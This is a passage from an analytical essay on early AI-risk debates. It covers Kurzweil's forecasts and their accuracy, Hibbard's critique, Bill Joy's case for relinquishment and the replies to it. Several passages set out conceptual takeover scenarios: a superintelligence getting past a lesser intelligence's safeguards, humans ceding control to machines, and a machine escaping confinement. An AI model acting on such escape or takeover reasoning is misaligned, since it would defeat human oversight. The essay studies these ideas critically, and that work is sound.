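Kurzweil knew that a fast computer isn't intelligent without the right software, and he planned to get the software from the brain. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and researchers had already modelled a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He thought that in the 2020s billions of "nanobots", robots the size of blood cells or smaller, would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its workings. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. By the end of that decade, he expected a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a judge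 exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

Kurzweil had already named 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Ten years earlier he had given only a range, from the early 2020s to the late 2030s, as he recalled in a talk from about 2017 (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*). He based the 2029 date on both the hardware curve and his guess about how quickly scientists would come to understand the brain.

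He derived 2045 from hardware alone:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world will spend $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. So each year's new computers will provide 10²⁶ calculations per second.
3. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each also make 10²⁶. Each year's new computers will therefore equal all living human brains.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so each year's new computers will have a billion times the power of all those brains.

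Going from step 1 to step 4 takes about thirty doublings in about thirteen years, or one every five months. Kurzweil also gave a higher figure for the early 2030s, 10²⁰, for special-purpose chips and borrowed time on other people's computers. Starting from that figure, one doubling every eight months would reach step 4. His appendix doesn't reach the figure in step 4 until 2049, four years later, but that difference hardly matters in a forecast of this kind.

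The bigger weakness is that he treated computing power as intelligence. A billion times as many calculations won't make a civilisation a billion times as clever unless somebody knows what to calculate. The threshold is also arbitrary. He could equally have chosen a thousand or a trillion times the power of all human brains, and each would have given a different year.

### Why he thought the machines would share our values

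Kurzweil saw computers as tools that extend our reach, like a stick used to pick fruit. In the Council on Foreign Relations talk he said that phones were already "brain extenders", and that it made little difference whether they were inside or outside the body. Our ancestors gained extra neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, some two million years ago, which brought language, art and music. He expected that people would now add an artificial neocortex, running on distant computers, and that the results would be just as good.

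Kurzweil thought that people who refused the additions would be safe as well. In the 2001 essay, he predicted that superhuman minds would seem to these people like "transcendent servants", and that looking after ordinary humans would take only a trivial part of such minds' abilities. That may be true, but being able to look after humans easily doesn't give these minds a reason to do it.

Leaving aside the merger, Kurzweil's view of AI risk was bleak. For nanotechnology he described a safeguard called the "broadcast architecture", in which a machine has to get a code from a central server before it can copy itself. He thought such measures would probably prevent accidents, though a determined attacker might get round them. Against AI, he thought they would fail. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that there was "no purely technical strategy that is workable in this area", since a greater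 intelligence would always find a way past the measures of a lesser one.

Kurzweil recommended encouraging liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society now, and keeping an open market in which each new technology has to win acceptance. He expected AI to develop within that society, and eventually inside people's brains, and to reflect our values "because it will be us". He admitted that the advice was vague and the strategy "certainly not foolproof".

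The market part of this argument is weak, because customers who can refuse a product that harms them can't so easily refuse one that harms somebody else, or one whose faults appear only after everybody has come to depend on it.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, criticized Kurzweil's argument about values. In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, an email sent in May 2006, he quoted both of Kurzweil's statements and replied that the values of some humans "have led to much misery for other humans" (Hibbard, 2006). He warned that if a few people became radically more intelligent than the rest and kept all their competitive instincts, they might create a society that most people wouldn't want. Hibbard wanted governments to regulate intelligent machines, and engineers to design machines that don't want to harm people.

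Hibbard was right. "It will be us" reassures only people who are happy to be governed by whichever of us gets the enhancements first. The reader of Vinge's draft who foresaw "a rather sinister elite" had made much the same point in 1993. Hibbard's alternative also shows a gap in Kurzweil's reasoning about technical measures. A clever machine has a motive to escape confinement but no obvious motive to escape its own goals, so the difficulty lies in giving it the right goals.

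Hibbard's objection grants that the merger happens. But a company or government could build a superintelligent machine without connecting it to anyone's brain, and merging people with other machines would not give that one human values. The best reply on Kurzweil's behalf is that enhanced people would be intelligent enough to control it, but they would have to exist before the machine did and keep up with it afterwards.

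His own timetable makes the first condition doubtful. He predicted a machine with human-level ability by 2029, but in the 2001 essay he didn't expect workable nanobots before about 2030. So far that gap has widened. By 2026 many companies were selling powerful AI systems that run in data centres, while brain implants were still used only to treat illness and disability.

The second condition is no easier to meet. By Kurzweil's figures, signals in electronic circuits travel about three million times faster than signals in nerves. An enhanced person who waits for the biological part of the brain to approve each decision will therefore lose to a machine with no biological part. The person could leave more decisions to the electronic part, but that part's values would then determine those decisions, which brings back the original problem.

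Kurzweil partly conceded this. He expected a "postbiological era" to follow the merger, and wrote only that "it is to be hoped" that our values would remain influential in it. He also warned that hackers might influence nanobots inside people's brains, so merging could give a hostile machine a new way to attack us. The merger might make superintelligence good for the people who merge, but it doesn't protect anyone from a machine that stays separate.

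### How well did the forecasts do?

Kurzweil said in about 2017 that the price of computing was exactly where his 1981 projection had put it. The curve he published in 2005 has been less accurate. For 2025 it predicts about 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000. The $2,000 graphics card mentioned earlier does 10¹⁴, or 5 × 10¹³ for $1,000, which is a thousand times too few. The shortfall is still large after allowing for inflation and for the card's ability to do about thirty times as many of the very rough calculations that neural networks use.

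If $1,000 bought 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000, as the curve indicates, the doubling time since then has averaged between 15 and 21 months, depending on the kind of calculation. That is still impressive progress. But the doubling time was supposed to be under a year by now, and it hasn't shortened at all, so the growth has been exponential rather than double exponential.

His forecast for supercomputers was more accurate. Their builders could spend more money as well as buy better chips. He expected one to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011.

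The best general test of such forecasts came from Béla Nagy and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronics and energy equipment. They then tested six formulas for predicting costs. For various past years, they fitted each formula to the data up to that year and compared its forecasts with actual costs in later years.

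Wright's law, which holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total quantity ever made doubles, gave the most accurate forecasts. A general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, was close behind. Production tended to grow exponentially, so it made little difference whether a forecaster counted years or units.

This is good support for Kurzweil's basic habit of extending exponential trends, but it doesn't support his second exponential, which wasn't among the six formulas. And if Wright's law is correct, costs fall because people make more of the product, so progress will slow when the market stops growing. The study also covered the cost of things people already knew how to make, and in 2013 nobody knew how to make a human-level AI.

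Kurzweil's favourite example of success has the same limitation. Halfway through the Human Genome Project, scientists had read 1% of the genome, and critics concluded that the rest would take centuries. He pointed out that 1% is seven doublings away from 100%, and the project finished on time. But reading the second half of a genome is the same job as reading the first half, and scientists knew how long the genome was. They have no such measure of how far they are from understanding the brain.

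Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, made this the centre of his criticism in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument in steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain scientifically, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Scientists have barely begun to understand the brain, and would have to speed up enormously to finish by 2045.

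Allen and Greaves expected progress to slow down, because of what they called the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their explanation that the more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find and the more they realise they have left to learn. Copying a brain wouldn't avoid the problem. In a passage that appears in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they compared it to simulating a bird's flight from a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy, which doesn't show how the parts work together.

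In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. His main reply was that the brain's design must be fairly simple because it comes from the genome. He had explained this more fully in *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006), a transcript of his debate with the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter. The genome holds about 800 million bytes, much of it repetition. Without the repetition, it would take up 30 to 50 million bytes, which Kurzweil thought engineers could manage.

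A short set of instructions can still produce something very hard to understand. The genome also works only inside a living cell, and a brain needs years of experience before it can do much. Kurzweil's argument shows that nature can grow a mind from fairly few instructions, but not that scientists can work out how that mind operates. A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) had already doubted that copying a brain in detail would reveal its higher-level structure.

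The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon had a better answer to Allen. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), he argued that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. He was thinking of brain scans, but his point applies more widely. Engineers built today's AI systems without first decoding the brain. They wrote fairly short programs, trained them on vast amounts of text and other data, and still can't explain much of what the programs learned.

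Allen was therefore right about the brain but overestimated how much it mattered. In December 2006 Kurzweil promised models of all the brain's several hundred regions within twenty years, and nobody is close to having them. Yet ordinary chatbots now easily infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance, which Allen gave as an example of something computers couldn't do. A commenter in the forum thread *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule* suspected that by the time AI could do that, human-level AI wouldn't be far off. Kurzweil's date for AI may turn out to be about right even though he was wrong about how it would be built.

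His forecasts about everyday life are easier to check, because *The Age of Spiritual Machines* listed many of them for 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil graded the 2009 list himself in 2010. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, later asked volunteers from the web forum LessWrong to grade both lists.

| Who graded | Year the forecasts were for | Number of forecasts | Share judged right |
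|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil (2010) | 2009 | 147 | 86% "entirely" or "essentially" correct |
| Armstrong's volunteers (2013) | 2009 | 172 | About 42% true or "weakly true" |
| Armstrong's volunteers (2020) | 2019 | 105 | About 24% true or "weakly true" |

The totals for 2009 differ because the graders divided the same text in different ways and disagreed about what counts as a success. A generous grader might count a forecast as true if the device exists in a few laboratories or shops, while a strict one would check whether people use it. Kurzweil also predicted that by 2009 computers would "disappear", and that glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina. That forecast was wrong. Armstrong's graders were unpaid volunteers, but they had less at stake than Kurzweil. Their figures are more believable than his, and much more believable than the "96 percent, 98 percent"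 that his host at the Council on Foreign Relations cited when introducing him.

The fall from 42% to 24% suggests his forecasts get worse as they reach further ahead. He has also forecast badly when applying the law to things other than information. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he claimed in 2009 that by 2024 technology would return him to a biological age of forty, which it did not. In 2024 he said that from 2029 medical progress would give diligent people back at least a year of life for every year that passed.

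### The 2029 forecast today

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029 and the Singularity to come in 2045. He expected people to connect their brains to the cloud during the 2030s. So in his latest timetable, too, AI that is separate from humans arrives before the merger that is supposed to make it safe.

Whether a program has already passed the Turing test depends on the rules. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at once. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of person, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil $20,000 that no machine would pass a harder version by 2029, in which each judge spends two hours with each candidate.

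Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is much less shocking than it once was. He recalled that the AI experts at a Stanford conference on his 1999 book expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years, and that a quarter of them thought it would never come. By 2006 the usual answer at a conference at Dartmouth College was fifty years, and by about 2017 it was twenty to thirty. In July 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus showed August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", so 2029 falls between the two.

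Other forecasters expect a much later date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a survey from that spring, in which the median date was 2050 among experts who assumed that such AI would arrive this century. But the survey's definition required a system to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a much harder test than passing for human in a conversation. The institute also thought recent benchmark results showed that its median expert was underestimating the pace of progress.

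## What did Bill Joy warn of, and could dangerous research be given up?

Bill Joy found Kurzweil's forecasts believable but drew the opposite conclusion from them. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might drive humanity to extinction, and that people should stop pursuing the most dangerous parts of all three. He called this "relinquishment". *Wired*, which had enthusiastically promoted digital technology throughout the 1990s, published the essay in April 2000.

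Vinge and the Extropians had already described most of the dangers, but Joy had a different kind of standing because he had co-founded Sun and written much of Berkeley Unix, an operating system that spread through universities and the early internet. Karin (2000), a supercomputing director who wrote about the essay, noted that Joy had also co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee.

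### How he came to write it

In the autumn of 1998, Joy was in a hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument with Searle from a conference panel. Kurzweil expected people to become robots or merge with them. Searle thought this was impossible because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it was published, and Joy felt sure that it understated the dangers.

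The passage in Kurzweil's book that troubled Joy most was a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", though readers learn this only when they turn the page. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people over 17 years, and one badly injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist who later debated consciousness with Kurzweil. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning in the passage.

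Kaczynski supposed that machines would one day do everything better than people, and described two ways this could go:

- **People let the machines decide.** Nobody hands over power and no machine seizes it. Machines simply make better decisions, so people leave more and more to them, until society is too complicated for anyone to run unaided. Turning the machines off would then amount to suicide.
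- **A small elite keeps control.** It no longer needs anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might exterminate everybody else, and a kind one would keep them healthy, occupied and about as free as domestic animals.

Searle's objection doesn't refute this argument, because people can come to depend on a machine that isn't conscious. But such dependence isn't inevitable. Airlines make pilots practise flying by hand even though the autopilot does most of the flying. A society could keep such skills alive too, if it noticed its growing dependence in time and accepted the expense.

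Joy then read Moravec's *Robot* and found it "surprisingly supportive" of Kaczynski. Moravec wrote that after the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, slightly more efficient mammals from the north wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He thought robots would do the same to us in a completely free market, because robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people couldn't afford to live.

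This could happen without any robot being hostile to people. The argument applies best to people who live by selling their labour, since owners of land or of shares in the robot industries would get richer. Moravec also thought that governments could tax those industries and support everyone comfortably, perhaps for a long time. That would work only as long as people controlled the governments, and Kaczynski expected them to lose that control.

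Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, a computer designer whose judgement he trusted more than anyone's. Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This is little reassurance, because gradual change can still be disastrous, as it was for South America's marsupials, most of which died out over a few thousand years after competitors arrived from the north.

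Joy's last reason for concern came from physics. He had been enthusiastic about Drexler's nanotechnology, and spoke at a Foresight conference in 1989, but physicists then persuaded him that it might not work. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronic parts made of single molecules were now practical. Joy concluded that by 2030 computers could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That takes twenty doublings in thirty years, or one every 18 months, which is Moore's law continuing for longer than he had expected.

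### Why he thought this was worse than the bomb

Joy compared the new technologies with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. His argument goes like this:

1. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons tended to need large programmes.
2. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics will need neither large facilities nor rare materials. Knowledge will be enough, and anyone can copy knowledge.
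3. Their products can copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but one robot or microbe can become many.
4. Individuals and small groups will therefore be able to cause destruction on a scale that used to require a state, whether by accident or on purpose.
5. Companies are developing these technologies for profit, with no clear line between civilian and military uses, so governments can't keep the dangerous work inside a few secret laboratories.

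He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

Step 2 is the most doubtful. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet it killed nobody when it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building in 1993. Practical skill is harder to copy than a published recipe. But this weakens Joy's case only for now, because better tools keep reducing the skill required.

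The power of self-copying is easier to check. Joy quoted Drexler's claim that tough artificial bacteria could reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days. A bacterium weighs about 10⁻¹⁵ kg, and all life on Earth has a dry weight of very roughly 10¹⁵ kg, which is 10³⁰ times as much. And:

2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰

A hundred doublings are therefore enough, and at one doubling an hour they take just over four days. Some bacteria can double every twenty minutes, but they haven't consumed the planet in billions of years because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. The calculation holds only for a machine that finds fuel and materials everywhere and has no enemies, and nobody has shown that such a machine is possible.

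Joy grouped the three technologies together, but he feared different things from each:

| Technology | What Joy feared | How soon | What has happened by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering | A deliberate or accidental plague | He gave no date, but thought the technology "very far along" | Laboratories can build some viruses from published sequences; there is no known attack with an engineered plague |
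| Nanotechnology | Self-copying machines that destroy the biosphere | Assemblers "quite likely" by 2020 | Nobody has built an assembler |
| Robotics and AI | Machines that displace people or rule them by default | An intelligent robot possible by 2030 | AI software has advanced much further than robots have |

Joy warned that one person could start a sudden disaster with a plague or grey goo, but his account of AI was mostly about machines slowly displacing humans, which no individual has to intend. He also rejected Kurzweil's idea that humans would merge with machines. He thought a mind that moved into a machine probably wouldn't be human in any sense we understand, so humanity could be lost this way even if nobody died.

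It is harder for robots to copy themselves than Joy thought. He wrote that it was "only a small step" from an intelligent robot to a robot species, but a robot that builds robots needs mines, power stations and chip factories, or control of somebody else's. Joy, who had worked on computer networks for 25 years, knew that software copies itself easily, but he thought that runaway copying would at worst take down a network. He was thinking of ordinary programs, and didn't consider what an intelligent program might do with the same ability.

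Joy's own addition to the debate about AI came from his work on software. He had struggled for decades to make it reliable, never to his satisfaction, so he doubted that engineers would get something as ambitious as a thinking machine right. This was a good reason to worry, and a rare one in a literature full of confident designers. But Joy didn't ask what a safe design would look like or discuss an intelligence explosion.

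### What relinquishment would take

Joy relied on other people's estimates of the odds of extinction. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk at 30% or more, and Kurzweil thought humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through". Joy considered two ways to escape the danger and rejected both.

Joy considered leaving for space, but he asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind, who would be most of us, and he suspected that our problems would follow the emigrants anyway. He also considered building shields, such as the nanotechnological immune system that Drexler had proposed and the Extropians had argued over. Joy thought that it might malfunction and attack the biosphere, as a body's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He extended the objection to genetic engineering and robotics, and claimed that any shield would be at least as dangerous as the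 threat. He gave no example, and the claim is plainly too strong for biology, since vaccines are shields and are far less dangerous than smallpox.

That left relinquishment. Joy thought people could hold back the most dangerous technologies only if they also stopped seeking some of the knowledge behind them. In practice this meant:

- inspection of laboratories and companies, much as for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, with checks online as well as on site;
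- new legal protection for trade secrets, so that companies could afford to open their doors;
- an oath for scientists and engineers, like the one doctors take, and the courage to report colleagues who broke it.

He admitted that the inspections would cost people some privacy and freedom, and that they would resist.

Joy's main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which President Nixon announced unilaterally in 1969 and which was followed by the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. These weapons took enormous effort to invent but were easy to copy, so by developing them the United States was doing its enemies' research for them. This is a better argument than an appeal to conscience, because it gives the leader in a field a selfish reason to stop.

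But the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Joy didn't mention. The convention also has no inspectors, and in 2001, a year after his essay, the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added them. So his best example lacks the inspections that he said relinquishment would need. The 1993 treaty on chemical weapons, which he mentioned only in passing, is a better model, because its inspectors visit ordinary commercial chemical plants.

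Joy's history of the atomic bomb is discouraging too. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put nuclear work under an international agency, but it failed even though only one country had the bomb. Joy concluded that people must agree before a race begins. He thought this might be easier without a war on, but harder because there was money to be made.

Joy also never said exactly which research should stop. By his own reasoning, inspection is easier the more clearly inspectors can tell forbidden work from legitimate work. They can recognise a smallpox virus, but in 2000 nobody could have told them which AI programs would lead to a dangerous machine and which to better spam filters.

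Joy's proposal is more workable for AI than his own argument implied. Contrary to step 2, training the most capable AI systems takes enormous data centres and specialised chips that only a few factories can make. Governments can find these data centres, which matters for the 2026 calls to slow AI. A finished system is harder to control, because anyone who gets hold of its files can copy them.

### The symposium at Stanford

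Joy defended relinquishment in public on 1 April 2000, at a symposium at Stanford University called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had organised it. In spite of the date, "the question was serious", as one panellist wrote in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* An attendee's report, Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), put the crowd at 700 to 800. Another attendee, Craig Kaplan, took notes on each speaker, and Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000) prints extracts from them:

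| Speaker | Position |
|---|---|
| Bill Joy | For relinquishment, as the only realistic approach |
| Hans Moravec | Against: the technologies are too easy to develop for anyone to stop them |
| Ralph Merkle, nanotechnologist | Against: without research people don't know what they are talking about, bad people will get the technology anyway, and it can save lives |
| Ray Kurzweil | People communicating over the internet can act as an immune system against misuse |
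| John Holland, computer scientist | Set up bodies to regulate and discuss the dangers, and avoid mistakes that nobody can undo |
| Kevin Kelly, of *Wired* | Train the machines to be good citizens, then let them go their own way, like children |
| Frank Drake, astronomer, and John Koza, computer scientist | No position in the notes; they spoke about radio telescopes and about programs that evolve |

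Nobody in the notes backed Joy, but Hofstadter hadn't assembled a cross-section of experts. He wanted speakers who took thinking machines seriously, and most people who did in 2000 were enthusiasts. Mike Linksvayer pointed out on the Extropians' list that nobody on the panel held the view, often attributed to Searle, that intelligence requires a biological brain.

Moravec made the fullest case against Joy that day, in a talk that survives in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*. He put the chance of stopping the technologies at "essentially zero", because a company that improves a process even slightly grows at its competitors' expense. He said an artificial disease might do considerable damage, but a thousand times as many people would then work on a cure as had worked on the disease. That may be so, but the extra people won't help much if the disease spreads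 faster than they can work. Moravec also said that people could use robotics to "evade" biological attacks altogether, since they might by then have moved into machines. This wouldn't protect those who hadn't.

The sharpest exchange was between Joy and Merkle, who sat next to each other. Joy asked whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive, and according to the attendee, Merkle avoided the question. Joy was right to ask it, because speeding up a technology makes people safer if it favours defenders, but if it favours attackers, Merkle's second argument becomes a reason to worry rather than to hurry. Bostrom later based a policy on this distinction.

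Late in the afternoon, Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy gave up all work on hardware and software because it might harm the world. Everyone laughed except Joy. Half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that going full speed ahead on everything was probably naive and that some caution was wise.

### Kurzweil's narrower version

That October, Kurzweil (2000) wrote in *Promise and Peril* that he often found himself defending Joy against people who thought the dangers were impossible. He thought he and Joy differed only over how much to give up. Kurzweil rejected abandoning a whole field such as nanotechnology. He argued that thousands of laboratories and companies were making things smaller for their own reasons, so nobody could cancel the field as a single project. He wanted "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. For example, engineers should not build machines that can copy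 themselves in the wild, and any machine that does copy itself should use the broadcast architecture, with its central server.

Joy had never asked anyone to abandon all of genetic engineering. He wrote that rice with added vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. But he was vague enough about the limits that Kurzweil thought he wanted to abandon the whole field. Kurzweil's version is better because an engineer can tell what it forbids. Its weakness is that both examples come from nanotechnology. Kurzweil named no AI research that people should give up, so he offered no alternative to Joy's proposal for the technology that has turned out to matter most. He later wrote that no purely technical strategy would work against a superior intelligence.

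Kurzweil also argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where it "would continue unimpeded by ethics or regulation" and terrorists would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. The Soviet weapons programme shows that a powerful state can continue banned work in secret. For everyone else "unimpeded" is wrong, because a secret laboratory can't advertise for staff, order equipment openly or learn from published work in a field that has stopped publishing. A ban might well leave the worst people ahead, but their research would advance much more slowly.

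In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil went further and claimed that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop the advance. How much coercion stopping it would take depends on what inspectors have to watch. If a dangerous experiment needs only a kitchen and a few hundred dollars, they would have to watch everybody and Kurzweil would be right, but they could leave nearly everybody alone if it needs a billion-dollar building. His own plan had this problem too, since it included computer-assisted police surveillance.

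Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences would work. People had feared that they would destroy computer networks, but the damage came to much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefits of computing. Computer viruses don't kill people, but Kurzweil thought this strengthened his case, because people would take a lethal threat far more seriously.

But an average is the wrong measure of a danger that only has to succeed once. Suppose that defenders stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts to release something that would end civilisation. The chance that they stop all of the first thousand is:

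0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. Antivirus companies can fail often and learn from it, because their customers can wipe the machine and start again.

### More's charge of ignorance

Max More answered Joy for the Extropians in May 2000, in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He accused Joy of a "public show of ignorance". He wrote that Joy hadn't read the people who had spent years on these questions, gave the Foresight Institute no credit for planning against the dangers, and ignored Kurzweil's more plausible scenario in which people merge with machines.

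Most of Max More's criticism is wrong. Joy had reread *Engines of Creation*, briefly mentioned Foresight's work, and explained why he disliked the idea of a merger. More even got the essay's opening wrong, placing Moravec in the hotel bar instead of Searle. More had a better case on shields, which the Extropians had examined in more detail than Joy did. Others had also told Joy that his worries were not new. He answered that knowing about a danger is no excuse for doing nothing about it.

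More's stronger objection was practical. He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such benefits and military uses, and that if only the responsible ones did, they would be disarming themselves while the rest did not. He added that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but that failure was only partial. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and half a century later nine had it. Imperfect controls can still delay the spread of a dangerous technology for decades. This helps Joy's case only so far, because by his own argument nuclear weapons are easier to control than things that need no rare materials.

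More also thought relinquishment was wrong in itself. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction" of humanity, and blamed Joy for ignoring the people whom the new technologies could save. Roughly 50 million people died each year around 2000, out of 6 billion. If the technologies would have prevented all those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean 500 million deaths, or a twelfth of everyone alive. So even if future generations count for nothing, the delay is worth it when it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about eight percentage points. A reduction that large isn't absurd if the risk starts at Leslie's 30%, but a permanent ban would be much harder to justify.

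Max More wouldn't have accepted this calculation. He thought relinquishment had practically no chance of succeeding. He also wrote that it might not be right even if it improved the odds of survival, because he found "mere survival" inadequate, a view few of the people whose survival was in question would have shared.

In 2004 More generalized his position into the Proactionary Principle. He meant it to replace the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires people to hold back a technology until someone shows it is safe. More started instead from the value of freedom to innovate. He argued that anyone proposing a restriction should count the benefits it would prevent as carefully as the harms, estimate both from science rather than public fear, and choose measures in proportion to the size and probability of the harm.

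This is sensible for a new drug, because patients can die waiting for approval as well as from side effects. It gives little guidance on extinction, since nobody could measure the probability. A 1% chance of killing six billion people amounts to 60 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance to 600,000. Which restrictions are "proportionate" depends on that probability, which the two sides would have guessed very differently.

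### Does society adapt in time?

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid thought that both Joy and his opponents looked at technology too much in isolation. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) recalled forecasts from the 1950s that every home would have its own nuclear generator. Protesters, regulators, treaties and the neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had slowed nuclear power "to a crawl". Boycotts had similarly held back genetically modified food companies that seemed unstoppable a year earlier. Brown and Duguid thought Joy saw technology as unstoppable because he had left out the people who would slow it down.

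In a longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) wrote that experts in 1974 expected about 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but there were about 100. Malthus had calculated in the 1790s that by 2000 the population would be 256 times larger and food production only nine times larger, but the population grew sixfold and food kept up. They also wrote that people could contain self-copying machines by controlling their surroundings, because Merkle had told them that artificial replicators work only in carefully controlled conditions.

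Their nuclear example counts against Kurzweil and More at least as much as against Joy. If ordinary politics cut the number of nuclear plants to a fortieth of what experts had forecast, a society can hold back a profitable technology without becoming totalitarian. But much of the resistance grew after accidents, and learning from accidents comes too late if the first one kills everyone. Genetically modified food recovered after an industry supporter told the *New York Times* that it was dead, and farmers now grow modified crops on about 200 million hectares.

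Brown and Duguid's argument was weakest on AI. They had criticised futurists for assuming that every obstacle would be overcome, but they assumed that machines would remain poor at learning and language. They wrote that robots couldn't learn "in any significant way", and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old. They thought artificial life would remain a metaphor rather than a threat until it could enter a debate, take a class or organise a cartel. They also cited an MIT conference where experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people at zero on a scale of zero to five. Chatbots now learn, and they can argue fluently.

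### Joy and Kurzweil on the same side

Joy left Sun in 2003 after 21 years. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, a Wired interview from that year, he was still worried about a technological apocalypse, and in 2005 he found an unexpected ally.

In October 2005 American scientists announced that they had reconstructed the influenza virus of 1918, which killed about 50 million people, and the government put its full genome on a public website. Kurzweil objected within days. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'* (2005) quotes him asking for "immediate steps" to remove the data. In a joint *New York Times* article on 17 October, he and Joy called the decision to publish "extremely foolish" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2005) and compared the genome to the design of an atomic bomb.

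Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, argued that the genome was more dangerous than a bomb design for two reasons. Using it required no plutonium, since someone could add the eight published genes to an ordinary flu virus. A virus could also kill tens of millions of people, whereas a bomb in a city might kill a million. They wanted scientists to publish useful findings, such as a mutation that might help explain why the virus was so deadly, but to share the whole genome only with researchers who needed it, under suitable security. They also called for international agreements to limit such publications and a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against viruses.

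Both men had shifted their positions. Kurzweil, who had warned five years earlier that prohibition drives research underground, was now asking governments and journals to suppress knowledge. Joy was asking for a shield, although he had dismissed shields as more trouble than they were worth. Their shared position was close to fine-grained relinquishment, which would let research go on but keep the most dangerous results out of circulation.

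They were also too late to keep the genome secret, as they admitted. Scientists had been publishing the virus's genes one or two at a time since 1999, and five of the eight were out before the announcement. Nobody had to decide whether to release the whole genome until most of it was already public. There has been no known attack with the 1918 virus in the twenty years since, which is reassuring, though a single attack could do great harm.

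Biologists have since given up at least one line of dangerous research. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* against creating "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life and which might escape every immune system. Some of them had been working towards making such organisms. They gave up one clearly defined project before anybody could make or sell the bacteria, which is much easier than giving up a technology that already earns money.

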